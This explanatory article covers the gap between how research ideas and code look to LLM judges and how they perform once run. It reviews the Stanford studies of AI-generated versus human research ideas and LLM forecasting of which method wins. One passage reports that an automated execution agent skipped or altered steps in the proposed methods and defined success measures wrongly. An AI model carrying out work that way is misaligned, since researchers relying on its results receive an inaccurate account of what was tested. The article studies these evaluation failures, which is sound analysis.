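# The ideation-execution gap: why code and research ideas that look better to a language model often do not work better

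## What does it mean to judge code or an idea without running it?

The ideation-execution gap is the difference between how good a research idea looks as a written proposal and how good it looks once somebody has carried it out. Similarly, a program can read well and still give wrong answers when it runs. Both problems are now common because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce code and research proposals faster than people can check them. Other LLMs therefore do much of the checking, often by reading the code or proposal without running it.

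### Judges that read

An LLM judge is an LLM used to score or compare outputs such as programs or research ideas. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, describes the judge as a function with four inputs: one or more items to assess, the criteria (such as correctness or readability), the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference, such as a program that already solves the task. The output is a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation and suggested repairs. Because the reference is optional, an LLM judge can grade work for which nobody has a reference answer.

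In pointwise judging, the LLM sees one candidate alone and gives it a score or a label such as "correct". In pairwise judging, it sees two candidates and chooses the better one. A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either candidate is any good, because both could be broken. Pointwise scores can in principle show this, but they don't help a user choose between two programs that both score 7 out of 10. Judges that work through a list of criteria can also be pointwise or pairwise. *CriterAlign* (2026) distinguishes a pointwise judge, which answers yes or no on each criterion for each response separately, from a pairwise judge, which looks at both responses and answers A, B or tie.

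Pairs are also useful for testing the judges. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench, a collection of pairs that each contain one good and one bad response. Researchers know in advance which is which, so they can count how often a judge picks the good one.

### Reading and running

Execution-free evaluation means judging code or an idea only by reading it. Execution-based evaluation means running the code or the experiment and measuring the result. For code, this is usually done with unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on a given input and check the output. A unit test for a sorting function might pass in [3, 1, 2] and check that the function returns [1, 2, 3].

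A research idea can't be run until somebody turns a page or two of prose into an experiment. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) divides the work between an ideator, which proposes the idea, and an executor, which implements and runs it. A person or a model can fill either role, and in that paper LLMs fill both. An idea counts as completed only if the run ends with a valid, non-zero result. Its score is the accuracy or the loss (a measure of error) that the system reaches on validation data.

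"LLM judge" and "execution-free" mean different things. He and colleagues also cover judges that can use tools, including tools that run code, and a judge that runs the program before giving its verdict is not execution-free. Some execution-free methods do not use an LLM judge, such as scoring a program by how closely its text resembles a reference solution.

All of these are called verifiers, which are procedures that score candidate solutions, by reading or running them, so that one can be chosen. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for procedures that score patches, which are proposed changes to existing code. Developers use the scores as a reward for training models and for best-of-N selection, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

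How does a verifier get a number out of reading? Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, train an LLM to look at a coding system's whole attempt at a task and answer yes (it solved the task) or no. They keep more than the bare answer. The model assigns a probability to each word, and the score is

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

so that a probability of 0.6 for yes and 0.2 for no gives 0.75. The labels in the training data come from unit tests, which means that this verifier learns from running even though it scores by reading.

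In another method, from Raghavendra and colleagues, an LLM agent first explores the repository (the project's full set of files) and writes a rubric, a checklist in which each item has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. An LLM judge then marks each item as met or not met, without running the patch. The patch's score is the total weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all items.

### Why people judge by reading

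The most obvious reason to judge code without running it is that running it takes work. Somebody has to write the tests and build an environment for them, with the right libraries and a sandbox, an isolated space where faulty code can do no harm. A large collection of tasks may need a separate environment for each one. He and colleagues mention web scraping and the training of AI models as tasks that are difficult or impossible to test. Research ideas take even more work to test. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) point out in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that in many fields, carrying out an idea takes so much time and so many resources that most evaluations have judged only the proposal, using LLM judges or small panels of people.

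A score from reading is also finer-grained. A test suite that reports only pass or fail doesn't distinguish among passing programs or among failing ones, even if one failing program is a single line short of working. Shum and colleagues make this argument for a continuous score, and add that the tests available for real projects are sometimes too specific or unrelated to the problem.

Unit tests do not measure some qualities of code, such as whether the next programmer will understand it, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether a comment is misleading. He and colleagues sort the criteria in the literature into functionality, which covers correct output and error handling, and quality, which includes readability and consistent style. Some outputs, such as a written summary of what a program does, cannot be run, so a judge can only read them.

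Raghavendra and colleagues warn that a verifier that only reads code can respond to surface cues such as style when the user wants to know whether the code works.

### A worked example

A small example task is to return the largest sum of a non-empty run of consecutive numbers in a list. For [2, -1, 3], the answer is 4, the sum of the whole list. Here is a tidy attempt.

```python
def largest_run_sum(numbers):
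    """Return the largest sum of a non-empty run of numbers."""
    best = 0       # largest sum found so far
    current = 0    # largest sum of a run that ends here
    for x in numbers:
        current = max(x, current + x)  # extend the run or restart
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

And here is a clumsy one, with no comments and no helpful names, that tries every run in turn.

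```python
def f(a):
    r = None
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i, len(a)):
            s = 0
            for k in range(i, j + 1):
                s = s + a[k]
            if r is None or s > r:
                r = s
    return r
```

On [2, -1, 3], the tidy program's `current` takes the values 2, 1 and 4, and `best` ends at 4. The clumsy program computes the sum of each of the six runs (2, 1, 4, -1, 2 and 3) and returns the largest, which is also 4.

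The two programs return different results on [-3, -1, -2]. Every run has a negative sum, and the largest is -1, from the middle number alone. The clumsy program returns -1. In the tidy program, `current` takes the values -3, -1 and -2, but `best` starts at 0 and `current` never exceeds it, so the program wrongly returns 0.

| Program | [2, -1, 3] | [-3, -1, -2] |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy, starts at 0 | 4 | 0 (wrong) |
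| Clumsy, tries every run | 4 | -1 |

A judge who trusts the comments and calls the tidy program correct makes a false acceptance (calling wrong code right), while one who reads the triple loop as confusion and calls the clumsy program incorrect makes a false rejection (calling right code wrong). Tests can lead to both errors too. The tidy program passes a suite whose only input is [2, -1, 3], and the clumsy one fails a test that wrongly expects 0 on [-3, -1, -2].

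Someone could write that last test in good faith. *Maximum-Sum Contiguous Subvector*, a university lecture note, gives a neat, commented procedure that starts at 0, and its closing comment describes the result as the maximum sum of any contiguous subvector. The procedure is right if an empty run counts, with a sum of 0. It is wrong here only because the task says "non-empty", and a reader who forgets that word will not find the fault however carefully they study the loop. Clumsier code can have the same fault. *Notes on Maximum Subarray Problem*, another teaching page, starts even its try-every-run version at 0.

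The clumsy program, however, is almost a restatement of the task. *The Maximum Segment Sum Problem* notes that a specification that lists all the segments, sums each one and takes the maximum is already an algorithm, though a slow one. A reader can check such a program by comparing it with the task nearly word for word, whereas checking the tidy program requires reasoning about what `best` holds at every step.

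### Three meanings of "better"

Which of the two programs is better? The word runs together three questions, and the example gives them different answers.

The clumsy program is better at doing what the user asked for, because the tidy one gives the wrong answer for every list that contains only negative numbers.

A program can be judged by how well it performs on a measure. If the measure is speed, the tidy program is much better. On a list of 1,000 numbers, it goes through its loop 1,000 times, while the clumsy one does about 167 million additions.

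An expert would probably take the tidy program and change one line, so that `best` starts at the first number in the list. That fixes the fault and keeps the speed and the comments.

A single score doesn't show how much of it comes from correctness and how much from other qualities. For example, a rubric might give 3 points for a correct result, 2 for going through the list only once and 1 for helpful comments. A judge who misses the tidy program's fault gives it 6 out of 6 and the clumsy program 3. A judge who catches the fault gives each program 3, so the wrong program ties with the right one even though the judge scored every item correctly. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should keep evidence from execution and evidence on code style side by side, because the best model depends on what the user wants from it.

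Research ideas raise the same three questions. The review form that Si and colleagues used for finished projects has separate ratings for faithfulness (whether the project kept to the original idea), effectiveness (how well the proposed method worked) and excitement. Human reviewers give all three ratings. An effectiveness score of 6 is therefore a reviewer's opinion of the experimental results, whereas *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* takes its accuracy figure directly from the run.

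An expert's preference can also depend on running the code. *BigCodeArena* (2025) gives the example of two models that each write code for a gallery website. Both pieces of code look reasonable, and users have trouble saying which they prefer. Once both sites are running, one shows a working, attractive grid of pictures and the other does not. People's preferences between websites depend partly on how the sites look and respond, which the source code does not show them.

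### Where the term comes from

The name "ideation-execution gap" comes from Si and colleagues, at Stanford University, who introduced it in a study in which researchers carried out ideas from human experts and from an LLM. They define the gap as a subtraction:

gap = review score after execution − review score of the proposal.

An idea that reviewers rate 6 as a proposal and 4 as a finished project has a gap of −2. In this study, the LLM supplied ideas and human experts gave all the scores, so the gap does not directly measure how well LLMs judge ideas. More than a year later, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still discusses the gap in terms of research ideas and whether the ideas that people judge to be better produce better research.

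Applying the term "ideation-execution gap" to code extends its meaning. A program has a judgement from a person or model that read it and a result from its tests, but not normally two review scores to subtract. The judgement and the test result sometimes disagree.

Papers on code describe two related problems. *SolidCoder* (2026) uses "Mental-Reality Gap" for cases where an LLM traces a buggy program without running it and predicts the behaviour the program should have had. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a paper on programming contests, uses "implementation gap" for cases where the plan is sound but the program fails. A judge who approved such a plan may have been right, because the error arose when a model turned the plan into code. A poor research result can likewise come from a poor idea or careless execution, so Si and colleagues had reviewers rate each project's code quality and faithfulness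 to the idea.

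## Do research ideas that read better turn into better research?

The most direct evidence comes from two linked studies by a Stanford team, which had experts score the written proposals in the first study and named the gap in the second.

### Scoring the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each. All the ideas were about prompting, which means improving an LLM's results by changing its instructions rather than retraining it. The team chose prompting because it needs little computing hardware, so people could carry out the ideas later. The writers chose from seven topics, including bias, coding and factuality. They had ten days and received $300 each, plus $1,000 for each of the five ideas that reviewers scored highest.

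The competing ideas came from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. For each topic, the agent searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked the rest. The experts scored three groups of 49 ideas, with the same topics in each group: the human ideas, the agent's highest-ranked ideas, and a set that Si picked by hand from the agent's output.

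A proposal's style can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it, so an LLM rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The agent's top-ranked ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human ideas' 902.

The 79 reviewers, who did not know where each idea came from, wrote 298 reviews. They gave scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. These are the averages per idea:

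| Measure | Human | AI, ranked by the agent | AI, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both AI groups scored significantly higher on novelty than the human group, whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. They also scored higher on excitement, but that difference was significant in only some of these analyses. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant in any of them.

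The overall score correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and novel (0.73) an idea seemed, but only weakly with its feasibility (0.10), so reviewers barely penalised ideas that would be hard to carry out.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it in about the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared experts' ordinary ideas with the best few of several thousand LLM ideas.

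### How well did LLM judges agree with the experts?

The agent uses an LLM judge to rank its proposals. To test the judge, the team took 1,200 submissions about LLMs to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, and rewrote them as proposals. They showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of one accepted and one rejected submission and asked which the conference had accepted. It was right 71.4% of the time. To turn such choices into a ranking, the agent ran a five-round tournament that paired proposals with similar numbers of wins.

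The judges did much worse on the study's own ideas. The team took the quarter of ideas that reviewers had scored highest and the quarter they had scored lowest, and measured how often LLM judges put an idea in the right group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 53.3% of the time with pairwise judging and 51.7% with pointwise judging. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 45.0% and 50.0%. The reviewing agent from the AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, scored 43.3%.

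Human reviewers hardly agreed with one another either. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two halves and compared them in the same way, the agreement was 56.1%, against 71.9% for reviewers of the ICLR submissions. No judge could have matched such noisy scores closely. The tests also differ because the ICLR proposals came from finished papers, whose authors already knew the results of their experiments.

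Newer judges do somewhat better on a different collection of proposals. *Ideation Arena* (2026) compares 14 LLM judges with more than 6,000 expert votes. The judges agreed with the experts on overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, with most in the low to mid 60s. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three judges exceeded 60%. When two proposals were of similar strength, the judges chose the longer one in 51% to 62% of cases, depending on the judge and the criterion.

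These figures show how closely LLM judges agree with experts about proposals, but the experts may be wrong about which ideas will work. *HindSight* (2026) instead compares generated ideas with research published later. Its LLM judges' novelty scores correlated negatively with the ideas' later impact, because the judges gave high scores to ambitious, broadly stated ideas that rarely matched later publications. This measure is also biased, since an idea too original for anyone else to have published would count as a failure.

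### Carrying out the ideas

Si and colleagues first tried to automate the execution with an agent that wrote code to test the ideas. The code ran, but the agent often skipped or changed steps in the proposed method or in the baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), and it sometimes defined the measure of success wrongly. So they recruited people for the second study instead.

Each of the 43 researchers who finished named their preferred topics and then received a random idea from those topics. Of these, 19 carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which kind they had. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. The study paid them $20 an hour, a $600 bonus and their computing costs. Each researcher handed in code and a paper of at least four pages. A panel of 58 experts, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews, four or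 five for each project. The team had registered its design and hypotheses in advance.

One of the human ideas shows the work involved. The idea was to make an LLM act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, using several LLMs with separate roles. One sorts the questions, one answers the harmless ones, one deflects the others, and one checks every answer before the user sees it. The proposal described each prompt in a sentence or two. The executor wrote full prompts, used software to improve them, and tested several models on three collections of questions. One small model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity fell from 49.5% to 24.6%, about what guessing among four answers would give. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. Reviewers gave the finished project an average overall score of 5.3.

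### Scores before and after

Four measures appeared on both review forms. The last column shows how much further the AI ideas fell than the human ones.

| Measure | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.912 | 4.903 | 5.778 | 4.729 | 1.039 |
| Excitement | 4.404 | 4.482 | 5.653 | 3.896 | 1.835 |
| Effectiveness | 4.833 | 4.782 | 6.003 | 4.125 | 1.827 |
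| Overall | 4.596 | 3.968 | 5.382 | 3.406 | 1.348 |

After execution, effectiveness scores fell by 1.879 points for AI ideas and by 0.052 for human ideas. The human ideas also kept their scores for novelty and excitement, but their overall score fell. The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterward, although none of the later differences is statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

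Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the second form, an effectiveness score of 3 means the method was mostly on a par with existing ones, and 5 means mixed results. The average human project scored just under 5 and the average AI project about 4. The average human project's overall score was about 4, which means "Ok but not good enough" for a major conference.

Did the better proposals at least become the better projects? Within each group, hardly at all. These are the correlations between an idea's score before execution and its score after:

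| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The most striking correlation, −0.32, would mean that the AI proposals that excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting projects. But none of the eight correlations is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation beyond about ±0.40 with 24 ideas and ±0.46 with 19. Reviewers who disagree with one another at both stages will also produce weak correlations, even if good proposals do tend to make good projects. The study therefore gives no sign that proposal scores predict results, but it is too small to rule this out.

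### Why the falls differ significantly and the final scores do not

After execution, human ideas scored 0.657 points higher than AI ideas on effectiveness. When the team treated each idea as one data point, the p-value for this difference was 0.266. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.) The two groups also differed in how far their scores fell after execution, with a p-value of 0.003.

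Si and colleagues explain the contrast by the variety of the ideas. Some ideas are much better than others, which blurs a comparison of two small groups, and comparing each idea with itself removes that blur. The argument is sound when an idea's two scores move together. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, then

variance of the change = 2 × (1 − r) × variance of one score,

where r is the correlation between the two stages. Subtraction reduces the noise only if r is above 0.5, and the highest correlation in the study is 0.21. Here the subtraction probably added noise.

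A better explanation is that the difference in falls is simply a larger number. It is the sum of the AI ideas' lead before execution and their deficit afterwards:

1.827 = 1.170 + 0.657.

Nearly two-thirds of it is the lead that the AI proposals started with. The significant result is therefore that AI ideas lost an advantage they had on paper. Whether human ideas lead to better research remains open, and the team acknowledges that it could not confirm its registered hypothesis that the final scores would differ.

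The analysis by idea is a safer guide than the analysis that counts each of the 181 reviews separately. In the analysis by review, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness (a new measure of technical quality) and overall score, though not on novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is. The team also used one-sided tests for the analysis by review, checking only whether AI ideas scored lower, and two-sided tests for the analysis by idea. A one-sided test typically halves the p-value when the difference is in the expected direction.

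### Could something other than the ideas explain the fall?

*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that running an idea also tests the skill of whoever implements it, so a poor result may reflect poor execution. In the Stanford study, the people who implemented human ideas and those who implemented AI ideas had published similar numbers of papers on average. Reviewers also rated their work almost identically, giving 6.48 out of 10 for faithfulness to human ideas and 6.42 for faithfulness to AI ideas, with code quality at 3.58 out of 5 for both. However, the average human idea took 113 hours to implement and the average AI idea took 94. The extra hours may have helped the human ideas, or the AI ideas may have needed less work.

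Executors could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups, such as choosing newer models or replacing unsuitable data. One AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist.

In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the executors replaced the planned human ratings of the LLM's outputs with automatic ratings to save time and money. One of these ideas, about adapting answers to different cultures, had impressed a reviewer of the proposal because native speakers would take part. An LLM judge replaced them, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that the results were hard to trust. But the overall fall in AI ideas' scores did not depend on these six ideas. When the team removed them, the average fall in effectiveness for AI ideas was slightly larger, at 1.921 points, and AI ideas still fell significantly more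 than human ideas on all four measures.

**Regression to the mean.** Ideas with unusually high first scores have often been lucky with their reviewers, so on average they score lower the second time, even if nothing changes in between. The executed ideas were assigned at random, not chosen for their scores, but a random group can still contain many ideas that got lucky.

The full pool of proposals allows a rough check on how much luck could matter. The executed AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two AI groups in the pool averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The executed human ideas averaged 4.83, against 5.10 for the pool. If luck explains all of these differences, a second round of scoring would lower the AI ideas by 0.4 to 0.5 points and raise the human ideas by almost 0.3. The AI ideas would then fall by 0.7 to 0.8 points relative to the human ideas without being executed,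 which is about two-fifths of the 1.827 observed. A sceptic could attribute even more of the fall to luck, since even the pool's AI lead in expected effectiveness was not significant.

Luck explains much less of the fall in novelty. The executed ideas had novelty scores close to those of their pools, so by the same calculation luck accounts for at most about a tenth of the extra fall. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was also significant across the whole pool, and it disappeared after execution.

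Of the 66 executors who began the study, 23 did not finish. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but uneven dropout can undo this. If people tended to give up on unpromising AI ideas, the AI ideas that remained would be better than average, and the true fall would be larger than the reported one. Giving up on unpromising human ideas would instead make human ideas look better than they are. Only one person left because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out. The others gave personal reasons, which makes a large bias less likely, although those reasons could include boredom with a weak project.

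The first group of reviewers judged plans and the second judged papers with results, so the two groups may have applied different standards. If reviewers scored all finished papers more harshly, scores for human ideas should have fallen too, but they didn't on three of the four measures. Different standards could explain the larger fall in scores for AI ideas only if the switch from plans to papers affected those ideas more, and the reviewers' comments suggest that it did.

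### What the reviewers wrote

The team sorted the comments from both stages by subject. Reviewers of finished projects almost always discussed how well the method had performed, and they wrote much more than reviewers of proposals did about experimental design, missing comparisons with other methods, and cost. They noted that one AI idea did little better than a basic prompt asking the LLM to be empathetic. They objected that another used different measures from earlier work, an issue nobody had raised at the proposal stage.

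Reviewers of proposals had no results to discuss and often assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The same reviewer added that the method might well fail and leave nothing worth publishing. Another found a proposal exciting enough to publish if its experiments showed significant improvements. Such scores describe how good the research would be if it succeeded and leave out the chance that it won't.

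An invented example shows how this can favour the wrong idea. An ambitious proposal would make a paper worth 7 points if its method worked and 3 if it didn't, and it has a 30% chance of working. A modest proposal would be worth 5 or 4 points, and it has an 80% chance. A reviewer who assumes success gives the ambitious idea 7 and the modest one 5. The scores to expect after execution are

ambitious: 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2

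modest: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8,

so the order reverses, and the ambitious idea falls by 2.8 points while the modest one falls by 0.2.

In the first study, Si and colleagues found that human ideas tended to stay close to existing research and sometimes put feasibility ahead of novelty. One reviewer wrote that one such idea would not be groundbreaking but would probably work. Reviewers often complained that AI ideas had vague details, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions. They therefore noticed some of the problems when reading the ideas, but feasibility had almost no influence on their overall scores.

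Conditional judgement, or scoring an idea as if its method will work, is a plausible reason why the scores of AI ideas fell further, but neither study tested it directly. A test could ask reviewers to estimate both the chance that the method works and the value of the paper if it does. Conditional judgement also doesn't easily explain the fall in novelty scores, because a method that fails is just as new as one that works. Reviewers may have recognised a familiar technique once they saw it written out in full, or they may have lowered every score for a project that disappointed them. Changes in an idea's novelty score had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in its overall score. This is compatible with both explanations, and it means that the four measures don't independently confirm the gap.

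### Other fields and newer models

The execution study covers only prompting research, and only ideas that one person could finish in three months. Results may differ for projects that require training a large model or collecting a lot of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the study can't show how large the gap would be for a current model. ICLR accepted *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* in 2025 and the execution study in 2026, but no other team appears to have published a replication in which people carry out both human and AI ideas. Later work has instead tried automated execution, as *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes.

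Several papers have compared newer models' ideas with human research without repeating the before-and-after design. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine LLMs the titles and abstracts of a few earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and asked for a new idea. Another LLM then sorted all the ideas by type, and its labels agreed well with those of two human checkers.

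The LLMs repeatedly proposed connecting or combining existing work. A need to connect separate lines of work motivated between 47% and 64% of their proposals, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 23% to 39% of LLM ideas and 5% of human ones. A judge who reads proposals one at a time could easily miss this repetition, because a single LLM idea could look as precise as a human one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 for identifying a specific obstacle, compared with 2.56 for the published papers.

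Chen and colleagues did not execute any of the LLM ideas, so their results can't show whether combining existing methods leads to worse research. Their comparison is also uneven, because the human ideas had already survived experiments, revision and peer review. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same imbalance. Its LLM proposals scored 11 points below human papers overall. On execution, they scored 8 points lower if they resembled a human paper and 15 points lower if they did not.

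*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated and human economics research, scoring ideas and execution separately. The human research was better on both, by 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. If that holds more widely, weak ideas are a bigger problem for AI-generated research than weak execution. But the study doesn't follow each idea from proposal to result, so it can't show whether the weak ideas had looked good on paper.

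In a smaller comparison, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* pairs two versions of an idea from the same project, one that the researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. In blind judging of 26 pairs, a judge who read only the final text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten. Letting the judge look up related papers did not prevent this.

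## Can a language model forecast which idea will work?

Several teams have tested whether LLMs can predict which of two methods will score higher on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). Unlike a review score, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but someone has to run both methods to find it.

### Turning published papers into a test

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built their test from papers at major AI conferences. An LLM read each paper's results tables and described each method without giving its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfairly, so the LLM described each rival from the paper that introduced it. The team paired only methods whose results appeared in the same paper, because experiments in different papers can differ in ways unrelated to the ideas. The winner was the method that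 did better on more benchmarks. The team left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the papers. The most common mistake they found was a reversed measure, such as an error rate the LLM had treated as better when higher. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The final test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method that came out after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. Another 6,000 pairs, not checked by hand, served as training examples.

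The forecasting system combines GPT-4.1 with a search agent that looks for earlier papers about similar methods or their components. The agent can only use papers from before June 2024. Searching helped only when the agent summarised whole papers. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with the summaries. The abstracts biased it towards older ideas.

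The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the 6,000 older pairs. With the search agent's help, it scored 51.9% on the test set before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

### What would a guesser score?

Wen and colleagues conclude that untuned models do "no better than random guessing". This assumes that a guesser would score 50%, but their scoring rule makes that figure less certain. LLMs often change their answer when two options swap places, so the team asked about every pair in both orders and counted a pair as right only if the model chose the better idea both times.

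Under this rule, a model that guesses at random on every question scores ½ × ½ = 25%. A model that guesses once per pair and gives the same answer in both orders scores 50%. A model that always picks the first idea scores 0%, because its choice changes whenever the order does.

A model's score is the share of pairs it answers consistently multiplied by its accuracy on those pairs. On every other pair it chooses the same position twice, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Its accuracy on a single question is therefore

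accuracy per question = score + (1 − share answered consistently) / 2.

Several quite different judges could have produced GPT-4.1's score of 51.9%:

| Pairs answered consistently | Accuracy on those pairs | Accuracy per question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| 80% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| 60% | 86.5% | 71.9% |

The first judge is guessing. The third can usually identify the better idea, but position bias often changes its answer. That description probably overstates GPT-4.1's ability, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

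Without the search agent, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on 600 pairs, almost four standard errors below 50%, which is also hard to explain as consistent guessing. Either the model often changed its answer when the order of the ideas changed, or it tended to pick the losing ideas.

Some of the improvement after fine-tuning may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better knowledge of which ideas work. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of pairs before fine-tuning, its accuracy per question rose from 61.9% to at least 77%. That would still be a large gain, but smaller than the 25-point rise in the scores.

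### Forty-five pairs and 33 unpublished projects

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 natural language processing researchers and gave them 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the scores were known, raised the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%).

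With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 77% for the system and from 35% to 63% for the majority vote. A simple test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.14. The system may well be better than the experts, but a difference of seven pairs is too small to show that.

The experts also agreed only slightly more than they would have by guessing. Each expert matched the majority 75.1% of the time on average, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

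The team also tried the system on unpublished projects from the Stanford execution study. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%. Random guessing would do at least as well 8% of the time.

Two features of this test make the result harder to interpret. Each pair matched a new idea with its baseline, so if most of the new ideas failed, a forecaster could score well by always choosing the baseline. The descriptions also came from the papers that the executors wrote after their experiments, not from the original proposals. Those papers can specify details that the proposals left vague, so forecasting from a proposal may be harder.

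### Could the system be using shortcuts?

Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to its rivals, so a forecaster could often be right by always choosing the newer method, without understanding either one. To check for this, Wen and colleagues compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the newer method won with its accuracy on pairs where the older one won, and found little difference. A similar comparison for length showed that the system slightly preferred longer descriptions. The team also added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the system's accuracy stayed about the same.

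To find shortcuts nobody had thought of, the team had an LLM compare ideas the system preferred with ideas it rejected. The LLM suggested hundreds of differences, and 289 divided the test set evenly enough to be useful. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the winning idea had the suggested feature and 68.5% of the others. One of the largest gaps was for ideas tailored to a particular task, with accuracies of 80.6% and 62.0%.

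No single feature on this list explains the system's success, since its accuracy was above 60% even on most of the unfavourable pairs. However, the team acknowledges that it can't rule out the combined effect of many weak cues. Some cues may also be legitimate, since a method designed for one task probably tends to beat a general method on that task.

### A second set of pairs

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked methods by their benchmark results. Of these, 10,619 were for training and 869 for testing. Each pair is compared on one benchmark rather than by a vote across several. The paper uses the same scoring rule as Wen and colleagues but gives 25% as the score for random guessing.

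Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning, which is better than guessing. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest results and about 85% of the others.

The order rule strongly affects the small model's scores. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 2.7% when it answered without reasoning first. It was almost certainly choosing by position, because a model that ignored position and guessed would score about 50%. On the new test set, it scored 20.1%, but its accuracy could be as high as 60% if each order were scored separately. After training, the models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so some of the apparent 57-point gain comes from greater consistency.

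The main test also doesn't measure whether the model can predict the future, because Mule and colleagues split the ideas from each period between training and testing. The model had therefore trained on ideas from the same years, and often the same rankings, as the ones it was tested on. It could have learned, for instance, which families of methods usually win on a given benchmark.

A harder test used 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later. The fine-tuned model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, did slightly better, and the best scored 49.1%. One of them also scored 67.5% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues. The training therefore carries over to new material, but much of the advantage over GPT-5 disappears in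 unfamiliar fields.

### Why didn't the model's own reasoning help?

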